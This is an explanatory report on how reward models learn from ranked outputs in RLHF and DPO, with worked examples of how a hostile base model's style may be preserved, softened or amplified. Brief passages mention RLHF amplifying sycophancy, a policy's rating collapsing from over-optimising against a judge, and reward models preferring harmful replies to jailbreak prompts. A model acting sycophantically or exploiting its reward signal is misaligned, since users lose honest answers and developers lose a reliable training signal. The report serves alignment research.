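# Reward models trained on ranked outputs: how they can inherit, moderate or amplify the harmful styles of the base model

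## How does a reward model learn from ranked outputs?

A reward model takes in a prompt and a reply and returns a single numerical score, which is supposed to be higher the more people would like the reply. Chatbot developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a language model's outputs, the reward model learns to predict which ones they choose, and the language model then learns to write replies that score well.

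The outputs that people compare mostly come from the language model that the developers want to improve. This is convenient, but if the model tends to sneer at its users, the raters have to pick the best of several sneering replies, and the reward model learns from those picks. Training could then preserve the sneering, reduce it or make it worse, depending on details of the procedure.

### From replies to comparison pairs

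*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in full the best-known form of the procedure, which was used to train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. The researchers started with GPT-3, a language model trained to continue internet text, and fine-tuned it on replies that hired labelers had written to about 13,000 prompts. This report uses "base model" to mean the model from which training on rankings starts, which in this case is the fine-tuned GPT-3.

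The team then sampled several replies to each of about 33,000 prompts and asked labelers to rank them from best to worst. Most of the replies in this ranked pool came from the base model, and a smaller share came from later versions trained on earlier rankings.

A labeler ranked between four and nine replies at a time. A ranking of K replies gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four replies give six pairs and nine give 36. For example, the ranking A, B, C, D gives A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. The higher-ranked reply in each pair is labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". These labels don't show how much better the chosen reply was, or whether either reply was good.

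The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they processed all the pairs for a prompt together instead. The labels are also noisy, since labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons.

### From pairs to scores

To turn wins and losses into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring one reply to another depend only on the difference between their scores. Write r(A) for the score of reply A. Then

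P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will prefer A about 73% of the time. A difference of 3 gives about 95%, and equal scores give 50%.

Training adjusts the reward model so that these predictions fit the labels. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

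loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the loss is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B. The slope of the loss determines how strongly training corrects the scores. Its size is 0.27 in the first case, where training widens the gap between A and B, and 0.73 in the second, where training narrows it. Training therefore changes the scores most for pairs the model got badly wrong, and hardly at all for pairs it already gets right with confidence.

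Now add 100 to both scores. The difference is still 1, the prediction is still 73%, and the loss is the same. No amount of comparison data can tell a reward model that gives 2 and 1 from one that gives 102 and 101. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the point more generally: the added constant may even differ from prompt to prompt, and neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy changes. (Stretching the scores is another matter. Doubling them to 4 and 2 turns 73% into 88%.)

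Rewards have only relative meaning, and developers set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the labelers' own written replies averaged zero. A high score means that a reply ranks above the other replies to that prompt, or that the reward model predicts it would. If every reply was rude, the one with the highest score may just be the least rude.

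### From scores to a trained policy

Researchers call the language model being trained the "policy", a probability distribution over replies to each prompt. Three methods of using preferences are common.

The first, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy writes a reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the policy in small steps so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this on 31,000 prompts with no human labels at all, so at this stage the reward model is the only judge. They also subtracted a penalty for drifting from the base model. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence: the average, over the policy's own replies, of the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes a reply than the base model did. PPO then tries to maximise

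average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence.

Here β is the optimisation strength, so a larger β means a harder push towards reward. (Both papers just named use β for the weight of the penalty, so their β is the inverse of this one.) According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

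This objective has an exact solution. The policy that maximises it is

trained(y | x) = base(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x),

where x is the prompt, y the reply, and Z(x) a number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the trained policy is proportional to the base policy times the exponential of β times the reward. Suppose the base model gives reply A with probability 90% and reply B with probability 10%, and the reward model scores them 1 and 2. With β = 1, B rises to 23%. With β = 3 it rises to 69%. A constant added to both scores cancels out in Z(x), as it should. The formula also shows that the base model never quite leaves the picture. Its habits are the starting odds that the reward has to overcome, and a reply to which it gives no probability at all still has none after training. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula is the best simple guide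 to what the training is aiming at.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same formula and dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round, so that the reward of a reply equals (1/β) × log(trained/base) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. When this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry model the prompt term cancels, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

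loss = −log σ((1/β) × [log(trained/base) for the chosen reply − log(trained/base) for the rejected reply]).

DPO training raises the probability of chosen replies relative to rejected ones, most strongly where the policy's ranking of the two is most wrong. The policy acts as its own implicit reward model. In tests with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. It still needs ranked replies, which are normally sampled from the base model. When developers use an existing set of comparisons and don't have access to the model that generated the replies, Rafailov and colleagues advise fine-tuning the starting model on the chosen replies first. The policy then begins by imitating those replies directly, including their style.

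In best-of-N sampling, the developer draws N replies from the base model, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. The base model's weights do not change. This selection can make rare kinds of reply more common in the output. If the base model writes a certain kind of reply once in a hundred tries, about 15% of batches of 16 will contain at least one, and if the reward model scores that kind highest, one will be kept from each of those batches. Drawing more replies does not always improve the result. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, drew 100 programs for each of many coding tasks, ranked them with a preference model (their name for a reward model) and checked whether the top-ranked program among k samples passed its tests. For some models the success rate did not rise steadily with k,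 which they counted as a robustness failure in the ranking.

### The base model's two roles

The base model contributes to the reward model in two ways that are easy to confuse. It writes most of the replies in the ranked pool, and in many pipelines it also supplies the reward model's starting weights. Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model by removing the last layer of the fine-tuned language model (the one that turns internal activity into words) and training the rest to output a single number. Rafailov and colleagues describe the same practice as common.

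The base model can pass on a style through either role. The pool of replies it generates limits what raters can choose between. A reward model built from its weights may also begin with associations that the language model learned earlier, such as between a confident tone and a good answer, and the comparisons may or may not train these away. A developer can close one route and leave the other open, for example by ranking replies from an unrelated model while still building the reward model from the base model. Askell and colleagues added a training stage before fine-tuning on a small set of comparisons, in which their preference models learned from a large body of public rankings from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia edits. This reduced the data needed for fine-tuning, and presumably also taught the models some of the preferences of Reddit voters.

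### What counts as a harmful style

In this report, a style is a recurring way of writing that can vary while the task stays the same. Examples include length and frequent use of bullet points or the word "delve". A style is harmful when it wrongs the reader or someone else in a way the task did not call for, such as by insulting them or by hiding a fact because it is unwelcome.

Three invented examples illustrate harmful styles. A user asks how to undo a change in a code repository. "Use the revert command, as anyone who had opened the manual would know" gives the right answer in a hostile style. Removing everything after the comma leaves the same answer in a neutral style. Another user asks for comments on a business plan that fails because of an arithmetic error. "What a visionary plan! You might glance at row four some time" flatters the user and obscures the error. A third user asks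 for a summary of a dispute over rent control, and the reply reports what tenants "point out" and what landlords "claim". Each sentence could be accurate, and the slant would show only over many summaries.

Whether hostility is appropriate depends on context, since a playwright who asks for a villain's speech wants it. Ouyang and colleagues first asked labelers whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the output denigrates a protected class or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. These questions were for evaluation. For the training data, labelers put helpfulness to the user first where the criteria conflicted, so a correct but sneering answer could well rank above a polite but useless one.

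The trained models produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text. They showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias, so the same training can moderate one fault and leave another roughly unchanged.

### Why rank replies at all?

A developer who dislikes the base model's manner could have people rank replies, or pay them to write ideal replies and train the model to copy those. The main reason for ranking is that judging is easier than writing. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF, observes that people and models can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one. Most people could pick the better of two poems about a goldfish (his example) but would struggle to write one better than both.

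In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic compared ranked preference modelling with imitation learning, which trains a model only on the good example in each pair. They used models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters and measured how often each picked the better of two samples. On tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as judging summaries, ranked preference modelling did much better, and its lead often grew with model size. On tasks with a clear right and wrong, such as whether code passes its tests, the two methods performed about equally. Their explanation is that imitation learning must either use only the very best examples, which are few, or copy many mediocre ones, whereas ranked preference modelling can also learn from the mediocre ones. The experiment tested how well models recognise good text, not how well they write it, though Askell and colleagues expected writing to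 improve roughly in step with recognition.

Lambert also describes a drawback of ranking. A single score has to reflect helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and any influence from the interface. When a rater picks a sneering answer because it is correct, the label does not record that reason. The reward model has to learn from other pairs how much the sneer contributed to the choice.

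### Reward models and judges in 2026

Human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that developers also use automatic checks, mainly for mathematics and code, and rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. A language model marks a reply against each criterion and combines the marks into a score. Judging style falls mainly to reward models and rubrics, because no automatic check can settle whether a reply is condescending.

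Classic reward models, which output only a number, are still used. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, used a publicly available one, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and added a length penalty. It used only the prompts from an old Anthropic comparison dataset, not its replies or labels. A developer who adopts a public reward model inherits a pool of ranked outputs and starting weights that somebody else chose.

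Many recent pipelines instead use a language model as the judge. This can be an ordinary model prompted to say which reply is better, or a generative reward model, which is trained for the purpose and writes out its verdict. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses a generative reward model that gives each pair of replies two helpfulness scores from 1 to 5 and a ranking score from 1 to 6. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses one built from the Chinese model Qwen3-235B and trained on human preferences, which compares every pair of replies that the policy writes to a prompt. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also has its judge compare replies in pairs when no answer can be verified, on the grounds that such tasks benefit from relative judgments. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a prompted judge usually applies unwritten criteria,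 which a rubric makes explicit.

Whether number-only or generative reward models work better seems to depend on size. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), number-only models did better at seven to eight billion parameters but gained little from growing to 70 billion, while generative ones improved substantially between seven and 32 billion. Accuracy on a fixed test is an uncertain guide to how well either kind works for training a policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained against a specially trained judge that reasons before answering rose to a chess-style rating of 803, then fell to 501. At that same step, a policy trained against an off-the-shelf judge was rated 542. When the judges answered without reasoning first, the policy trained against the specially trained judge stayed ahead throughout.

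The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has gone furthest in merging the policy with the reward model. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops reward models that output only a number and uses the policy itself as a generative reward model. The policy works from rubric-guided data and a small set of human annotations, and reinforcement learning improves its judging and its writing together. Because the same weights write and grade the replies, both routes described above run through one model throughout training.

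## Why can ranking a biased model's outputs teach a preference for a milder version of the bias?

A ranking gives no information about replies that aren't in it. If the base model writes in a hostile tone, the ranking will include few or no courteous replies, so the reward model will have to score those by extending a pattern it learned from hostile ones, and there is usually more than one way to extend it.

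### One ranking, three reward functions

Suppose we score the hostility of a reply, s, from 0 (courteous) to 10 (abusive). The base model answers a question four times, with hostility 5, 6, 8 and 9, and the answers are equally good in every other respect. The rater dislikes hostility and always ranks the less hostile reply higher. The reward functions −s, −(s − 5)² and −max(s, 5) all fit this ranking.

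| Reward function | s = 0 (not in the pool) | s = 5 | s = 6 | s = 8 | s = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −s | 0 | −5 | −6 | −8 | −9 |
| −(s − 5)² | −25 | 0 | −1 | −9 | −16 |
| −max(s, 5) | −5 | −5 | −6 | −8 | −9 |

Each function ranks all six comparison pairs correctly, but they score the courteous reply differently. Minus s scores it highest. The squared function peaks at a hostility of 5 and scores the courteous reply below the most hostile one in the pool. The last function is flat below 5, so a courteous reply gets the same score as a moderately hostile one.

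These differences affect what the model writes after training. If the base model writes the courteous reply 4% of the time and each hostile reply 24% of the time, the formula for the optimal trained policy with β = 1 gives a different result for each reward function. With minus s as the reward, the courteous reply rises to about 95% of outputs. With the flat function, it rises only to 10%, and the reply at s = 5 makes up 62% of outputs. With the squared function, the courteous reply falls to less than one output in a hundred billion.

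Average hostility starts at 6.7 and drops in all three cases, to 0.3, 4.8 and 5.3 respectively. A developer who tracked only the average would see progress whichever function the reward model had learned. The fall in toxic outputs that Ouyang and colleagues measured is compatible with any of these functions.

### What more comparisons can settle

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward function "partially identifiable" when other reward functions fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. It treats a data source as a function that turns a reward function into observations. If two reward functions produce the same observations, a learner may learn either one, and the ambiguity does harm only if the two lead to different results when used.

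Skalse and colleagues proved that, when the orderings contain no errors, the surviving candidates can differ from the true reward only by changes that keep the order (and the zero point), or by arbitrary changes to events that can never happen. They studied an agent moving through a series of states and assumed that the comparisons cover every possible course of action. Four replies cover much less, so the ambiguity here is greater. If a learned reward is used in an environment where the agent can reach very different states, they write, it will "mostly depend on the inductive bias of the learning algorithm", that is, on which patterns the learner picks up most readily.

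Raters who sometimes make mistakes provide more information than raters who never do. Under the Bradley-Terry model, errors are more common when two replies are close in value, so the error rate reveals the size of the gap. Under minus s, raters should prefer s = 6 to s = 8 about 88% of the time, compared with 99.97% under the squared function, so enough repeated labels would distinguish the two. But minus |s − 5|, the negative of the distance from 5, gives the four replies 0, −1, −3 and −4. These have the same gaps as under minus s, yet the function scores the courteous reply at −5, below the reply at s = 9. The flat function also produces the same gaps, so no number of extra votes on the same four replies could rule out minus |s − 5| or the flat function.

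Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, reach the same point by showing that the Bradley-Terry loss is, up to a constant, the average mismatch between predicted and actual preferences over the pairs in the dataset, so pairs outside it contribute nothing. They also define connectivity, which is based on a ratio for any two reward functions the learner could represent. The ratio is how much the two functions disagree about the reward gaps in the training pairs, divided by how much they disagree about the replies on which the developer will use them. Connectivity is the lowest value of this ratio over all such pairs of functions, and the bound on the learner's error grows as connectivity shrinks.

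Minus s and the flat function agree on every training gap but disagree about courteous replies. If the learner can represent both, connectivity is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. In experiments with 16 synthetic items, Pukdee and colleagues varied how they drew the rejected items and found that low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy. High connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy, which makes sense for a worst-case measure.

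This explains how a reward model could come to favour a milder sneer, but not what would cause it to. There are three quite different ways this can happen.

### When every reply shares the trait

Suppose the reward model scores a reply from two features, hostility h and clarity q:

r = a × h + b × q.

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores:

r(A) − r(B) = a × (h of A − h of B) + b × (q of A − q of B).

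If every reply in the pool has h = 7, the first term is zero and the weight a drops out. Suppose A has clarity 3, B has clarity 1, and b = 1. A and B then score −4 and −6 when a = −1, and 10 and 8 when a = +1. The gap is 2 both times, so the predictions and the loss are identical. But a courteous reply with h = 0 and clarity 2 scores 2 whatever a is, so it ranks above both hostile replies when a = −1 and below both when a = +1.

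The comparisons don't change a here, because each update to a is proportional to the difference in hostility, which is zero. So a stays at its starting value, or drifts to zero if the developer penalises large weights. The comparisons neither reinforce nor correct any link between hostility and quality inherited from the language model.

Real pools will rarely be this uniform, but a small spread isn't much better than none. The information that a comparison carries about a grows with the square of the difference in hostility. If one pool has a tenth of the spread of another, the developer needs roughly a hundred times as many comparisons to estimate a equally well. (For linear rewards, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of the features, and a shared feature makes it zero.)

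*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an example of the same problem in a different pool of replies. If every rejected reply is obviously bad, the reward model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusals but nothing about subtle truthfulness.

A reward model can also fail to learn a trait that varies across the pool because raters overlook it. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models raters with limited attention. An even split of votes may mean that two replies are equally good, or that the difference between them is hard to spot. The Bradley-Terry model treats the replies as equally good in both cases, and Xing shows that more data of the same kind can't generally distinguish the two. This problem seems more serious for slant than for insults, since a reader can easily miss a slanted choice of verb.

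### When the best reply available becomes the target

On the second route, hostility does vary between replies, and the reward model learns to score replies by how closely they resemble the top-ranked ones. It gives its highest score to the mildest hostile reply in its training data and lower scores to replies that are either more or less hostile.

A theorem from Pukdee and colleagues shows why this is a natural thing for a reward model to learn. If the chosen and rejected replies to a prompt come from two separate sources, drawn independently, then the best-fitting Bradley-Terry score is

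r(y) = log (probability of y among chosen replies / probability of y among rejected replies).

The score depends on the ratio of how common a reply is among the winners to how common it is among the losers. For a courteous reply that appears in neither group, that ratio is zero over zero, so the learner has to assign a score that the rankings don't determine.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* (2026) applies this result to a common way of building datasets, in which the chosen reply is the best of N draws from the base model. Take the simplest variant, where the rejected reply is a separate single draw. If quality is finely graded, the ratio works out at

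r(y) = log N + (N − 1) × log F(y),

where F(y) is the share of the base model's replies that are worse than y. With N = 4, a median reply scores −0.69 and the best reply the base model can write scores 1.39. A reply better than anything the base model writes also beats 100% of its output, so the natural extension of the formula gives it 1.39 as well. That is the flat function from the hostility example.

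A learner that only approximates the two groups can do better or worse than flat. Suppose it describes each group with a bell curve over hostility, s, centring the chosen replies on 6 and the rejected ones on 8. If both curves have a standard deviation of 1, the log ratio is 14 − 2s, a straight line that keeps rising as hostility falls to zero. If the rejected group is twice as spread out, the log ratio becomes a curve that peaks at about s = 5.3. The courteous reply, at s = 0, then scores −9.3, below the −3.7 that a reply at s = 9 receives. The second case is plausible because picking the best of several draws from a bell curve produces a narrower group than the curve itself.

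### When the milder replies are also better written

On the third route, hostility varies and the rater objects to it, but another quality varies with it. Suppose the milder replies are also clearer, so that clarity (q) equals 10 minus hostility (h) in every ranked reply. The reward a × h + b × q then simplifies to (a − b) × h plus a constant, so a reward model can learn only the difference between the two weights from the ranking.

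The settings (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2) for (a, b) all give the four ranked replies the same score gaps, because a − b is −1 in each. The first penalises only hostility, the second rewards only clarity, and the third rewards both. A courteous but clumsy reply (h = 0, q = 3) and the best reply in the pool (h = 5, q = 5) score 0 and −5 under the first setting, 3 and 5 under the second, and 6 and 15 under the third. So even if the rater objected only to the hostility, the reward model could have learned to reward it.

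A penalty on large weights breaks the tie by selecting a = −0.5 and b = 0.5. These weights split the credit evenly and put the courteous reply ahead, 1.5 to 0. This happens to be a decent outcome, but it results from the penalty and the scale of the two features.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) tested reward models on a real dataset that omits the reasons for raters' choices. The dataset, from Anthropic, combines comparisons judged for helpfulness with others judged for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on the mixture learns without a record of which criterion applied. The test used pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract harmful answers. A model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for a model trained on the harmlessness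 labels and 25.1% for a model trained on both. The harmlessness raters' objection was clear enough in their labels, but the combined score traded it off against helpfulness.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe a theorem showing that a linear reward model can score one reply below another even when every rater prefers it. The model fits one set of weights to all the comparisons, so many comparisons about something else can outweigh the pair on which the raters agree.

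### How a score depends on the rest of the pool

When raters disagree, the make-up of the pool can affect how the reward model ranks even two replies that raters compared directly. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training orders replies by their Borda count, which is the average probability that raters prefer a reply to another from the pool. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give each reply any score.

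Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that also covers pools in which some replies are more common than others. When the loss is at its minimum, the average win rate predicted from the scores equals the actual average win rate for each reply. The predicted win rate rises with the reply's own score, so a reply with a higher actual win rate has a higher score.

For a single consistent rater, the Borda count is a percentile. The reply with hostility 5 has a count of 0.875 in the pool with hostility 5, 6, 8 and 9 (a tie with itself counts as half a win), but only 0.125 in a pool with hostility 0, 1, 2 and 5.

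When several raters rank two replies, changing who the raters are can reverse the order. Suppose a user asks a programming question. Reply A is courteous and correct but has no worked example. Reply B is sneering in tone but has a good worked example. Sixty per cent of raters prefer A because they mind the sneer, and the other 40% prefer B because they want the example. A reward model trained on this pair scores A higher by 0.41.

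Now the base model adds reply C, which sneers just as much as B and has a mistake in its example. The first group of raters ranks them A, B, C. The second ranks them B, C, A, since even a faulty example is more use to them than none. The win rates are now:

| | against A | against B | against C | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (courteous) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (sneer, good example) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
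| C (sneer, faulty example) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The fitted scores are now 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C, which puts B ahead of A. The reward model therefore predicts that 42% of raters prefer A to B, when 60% do. The raters' preferences haven't changed, and none of them thinks C is better than B. If A and B are equally common in the pool, the reversal happens as soon as C is more than half as common as either. A hostile base model could easily write that many bad sneering replies, and each one raises the better sneer's score relative to A's.

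*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports the same kind of reversal in policies trained on synthetic preferences. With two options, standard RLHF gave almost all the probability to the one that most raters preferred. Adding a third option shifted almost all of it to the other of the original two.

The ranking also depends on how developers process the votes. Many replace a split vote with the majority's choice before training, according to Halpern and colleagues. This ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example above, A wins both of its contests and comes first again.

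Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. Suppose a sneering reply is slightly more useful than a courteous one. It benefits 80% of readers by 1 point each, but the sneer harms the other 20% by 10 points each. The average effect is a loss of 1.2 points, yet the sneering reply wins 80% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank replies by average benefit from comparisons alone. They add that it would be dangerous to go to the other extreme and defer to whoever feels most strongly.

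The Borda count also favours broadly acceptable replies over divisive ones, as Halpern and colleagues point out. If some raters enjoy bluntness and others can't stand it, a mildly blunt reply may collect the most points without being anyone's favourite.

The distortion can also work against the unwanted style. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a pool of four replies, two of which have an unwanted trait. Raters lean towards the trait by one measure of direct comparisons, but the fitted scores are lower on average for the replies that have it. This can happen when no set of scores reproduces the raters' preferences exactly, which is also true of the programming example.

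### Near-duplicates and longer menus

Language models repeat themselves, so a pool of replies may contain one answer in many slightly different wordings. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that under standard reward learning, adding a near-copy of an existing reply can noticeably change the other replies' scores, however close the copy is.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this with descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions, then judged them while playing three types of rater with different interests in food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original pool gave romance the highest average score, but after the researchers added near-copies, art came first. When they gave less weight in the loss to replies that resembled many others, adding the copies barely changed the scores. The researchers say they chose this case to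 show the problem, and that it doesn't establish how common it is.

Asking raters to choose from a longer list can be worse, and the errors then disfavour the more common style. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) attribute these errors to an assumption called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on the other options in the list. For example, if people asked about their favourite pet divide equally between "dog" and "cat", adding "feline" to the list should take votes from "cat" and leave "dog" at one half. A model that makes the assumption and scores all three words equally predicts one third for each.

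Suppose 60% of raters prefer one style and 40% another, and each list has two replies in the popular style and one in the other. The two popular replies split the 60% and get 30% each, while the third gets 40%, so a reward model that fits these shares scores the less popular style highest. Xu and colleagues reproduced the effect with answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. Simulated raters chose GPT-4's answer over GPT-3.5's about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs matched the raters' preferences in about 70% of test cases, but one trained on lists of three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer matched them in fewer than half and tended to score GPT-3.5 higher.

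Xu and colleagues also derive a threshold for the two-style case. With pairs, a style needs the support of just over half the raters to win, however often the base model writes it. With lists of four and a base model that writes the style 80% of the time, it needs about 66%. This would happen to help if the base model were hostile, because the hostile replies would compete with each other and a lone courteous reply would gain. A developer who converts rankings into pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues did, largely avoids this flaw. Xu and colleagues consider it minor for ordinary reward learning from pairs.

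### The case for "less is better"

The squared and flat functions may be hard for a reward model to learn, simple as they are to write down. A reward model usually starts as a language model trained on a great deal of polite and rude text, so it probably already represents the difference. If hostility corresponds to one feature inside the model, and the reward is a weighted sum of features, then the reward can only rise or fall steadily along the whole scale. It can't peak at 5 or go flat there. Training on comparisons in which 5 beats 6 and 8 beats 9 will then give hostility a negative weight, and the courteous reply will score highest even though it was never in the pool.

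Pukdee and colleagues provide some indirect support. They froze the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, and trained only a weighted sum of them on 10,000 comparison pairs. They tested the resulting reward model on general instructions, with labels from another reward model. It was 82% accurate when its training pairs came from the same dataset as the test set, and 74% to 78% accurate when they came from three other datasets. So the existing features contain much of what a reward model needs, and a good part of what it learns from one dataset carries over to another. However, none of those datasets was missing one end of a scale, and the test didn't look at tone.

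The argument is weaker if hostility is several features rather than one. Suppose the replies at 8 and 9 contain insults, the reply at 6 contains a milder jibe, and all four are equally condescending. The ranking then teaches the reward model to penalise insults and jibes. The condescension cancels, so a courteous reply gets no credit for lacking it. Developers also usually train the whole network, not just the final weighted sum, so the reward model can learn more complicated functions than a straight line.

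When a fault is overt and varies widely among the ranked replies, the reward model probably learns that less of it is better. When every reply has the fault to a similar degree, the ranking provides no information about it, and the outcome depends on what the language model had already learned.

### An observation that would decide between them

The two readings predict different scores for replies outside the pool. A researcher could write the same answer at every level of hostility from 0 to 9, keeping the facts, length and clarity fixed, then train a reward model only on pairs from 5 to 9 and use it to score the rest. If the average score keeps rising as hostility falls from 5 to 0, the reward model has learned that less hostility is better. If the score levels off or drops once hostility falls below 5, the model has learned to prefer a milder version of the hostility in its training pairs.

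A bend at 5 could still come from the prompts or the scale. Training a second reward model on replies between 3 and 7 would test this. If the pool of replies causes the bend, it should move from 5 to 3.

A steady rise also needs checking, because the language model may have favoured courtesy before it was trained on any rankings. The researcher could reverse the labels so that the more hostile reply always wins. If the courteous reply still scores highest, the ranking may have contributed little to its high score in the original experiment.

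## What happens to the comparisons when one biased model writes all the outputs?

Studies of real datasets and trained models confirm that comparisons give little information about a trait that every reply shares, and that reward models can unintentionally reward a trait that accompanies good writing. The strongest evidence for the second finding comes from models that researchers built to test it.

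### What a dataset can measure

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties of a preference dataset. Its measurable preferences are the ways the two replies to a prompt differ. Its expressed preferences are the differences that predict which reply the raters chose. A trait that both replies always share, such as a secular outlook, is not measurable.

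Movva and colleagues list the measurable preferences by turning each reply into a string of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracting one reply's numbers from the other's. A small network called a sparse autoencoder describes each difference using about four features from a list of 32, and a language model puts each feature into words, such as "uses emojis". A regression that controls for length then estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of winning. Across seven datasets, these features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

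For two of the datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, people were asked to start conversations about values. PRISM's replies were sampled independently from 21 language models, and its pairs differ mainly in tone and style, and in whether the model engages with the question or declines to answer. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote several replies at once and was instructed to represent diverse values. Those pairs differ in content, for example in whether a reply brings up social justice, while the style stays fairly constant. Ordinary sampling therefore seems to produce more variation in tone than in viewpoint, which makes it easier for a reward model to learn about a hostile tone than about a political slant from the comparisons.

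Varied outputs don't guarantee useful labels, because raters may prefer the worse reply even when a good one is available. Jokes and an informal tone help a reply on Reddit and on LMArena, a website where users vote between models, but count against it in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. On LMArena, refusing a request lowers a reply's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, even though these refusals are often correct responses to toxic requests. Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the relabelled data picked the safe answer in 46.2% of test cases, compared with 8.9% before the swap and 25% for random guessing.

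### Training on a pool that lacks the wanted reply

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, created Community Alignment after measuring how narrow ordinary pools of replies are. They used two scales from research on the World Values Survey, one running from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) to self-expression. They had language models answer 60 everyday prompts, drawing four replies at a time. On average, only 15% of these sets included a traditional reply, and only 30% included a survival-oriented one. Making the models choose their words more randomly did not reliably widen the range. Yet in a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, preferences varied widely, and the models' English replies matched only 41% of those preferences.

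Zhang and colleagues then tested whether models could learn a preference from such a pool. A GPT-4o judge compared replies to the PRISM prompts and always chose the one closer to a given value, such as tradition. The team fine-tuned Llama models on these choices by imitating the chosen replies, by DPO, and by reinforcement learning with the judge supplying the reward. The same judge then compared each trained model's replies with the original model's. The trained models won about half the time, which is about what chance would give. Using replies from 21 different models did not help. When the replies came from one model instructed to make them diverse, the win rates rose to around 70% to 90%.

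This comes close to testing the hostile pool in the previous section. The judge often had to pick the slightly more traditional of two secular replies. If the models had learned from those small differences that more tradition is always better, they should have become clearly more traditional than the original models, but they barely changed. The judge's errors may explain part of this failure. The judge was right on about 78% to 86% of hand-labelled pairs, and probably on fewer when the replies barely differed. Human raters would also struggle to rank near-identical replies.

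### How far comparisons move a model's views

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' views throughout training. They collected 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" At many points, they sampled five answers to each question. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. The "drift" is the change in the average probability between two points.

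Most of the drift came early, when the models learned to imitate example conversations. A three-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real chats with GPT-3.5, became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration. On the topics tested, 72% of the answers in WildChat are neutral. The same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset with mostly supportive answers, became 15 points more likely to give a supportive answer.

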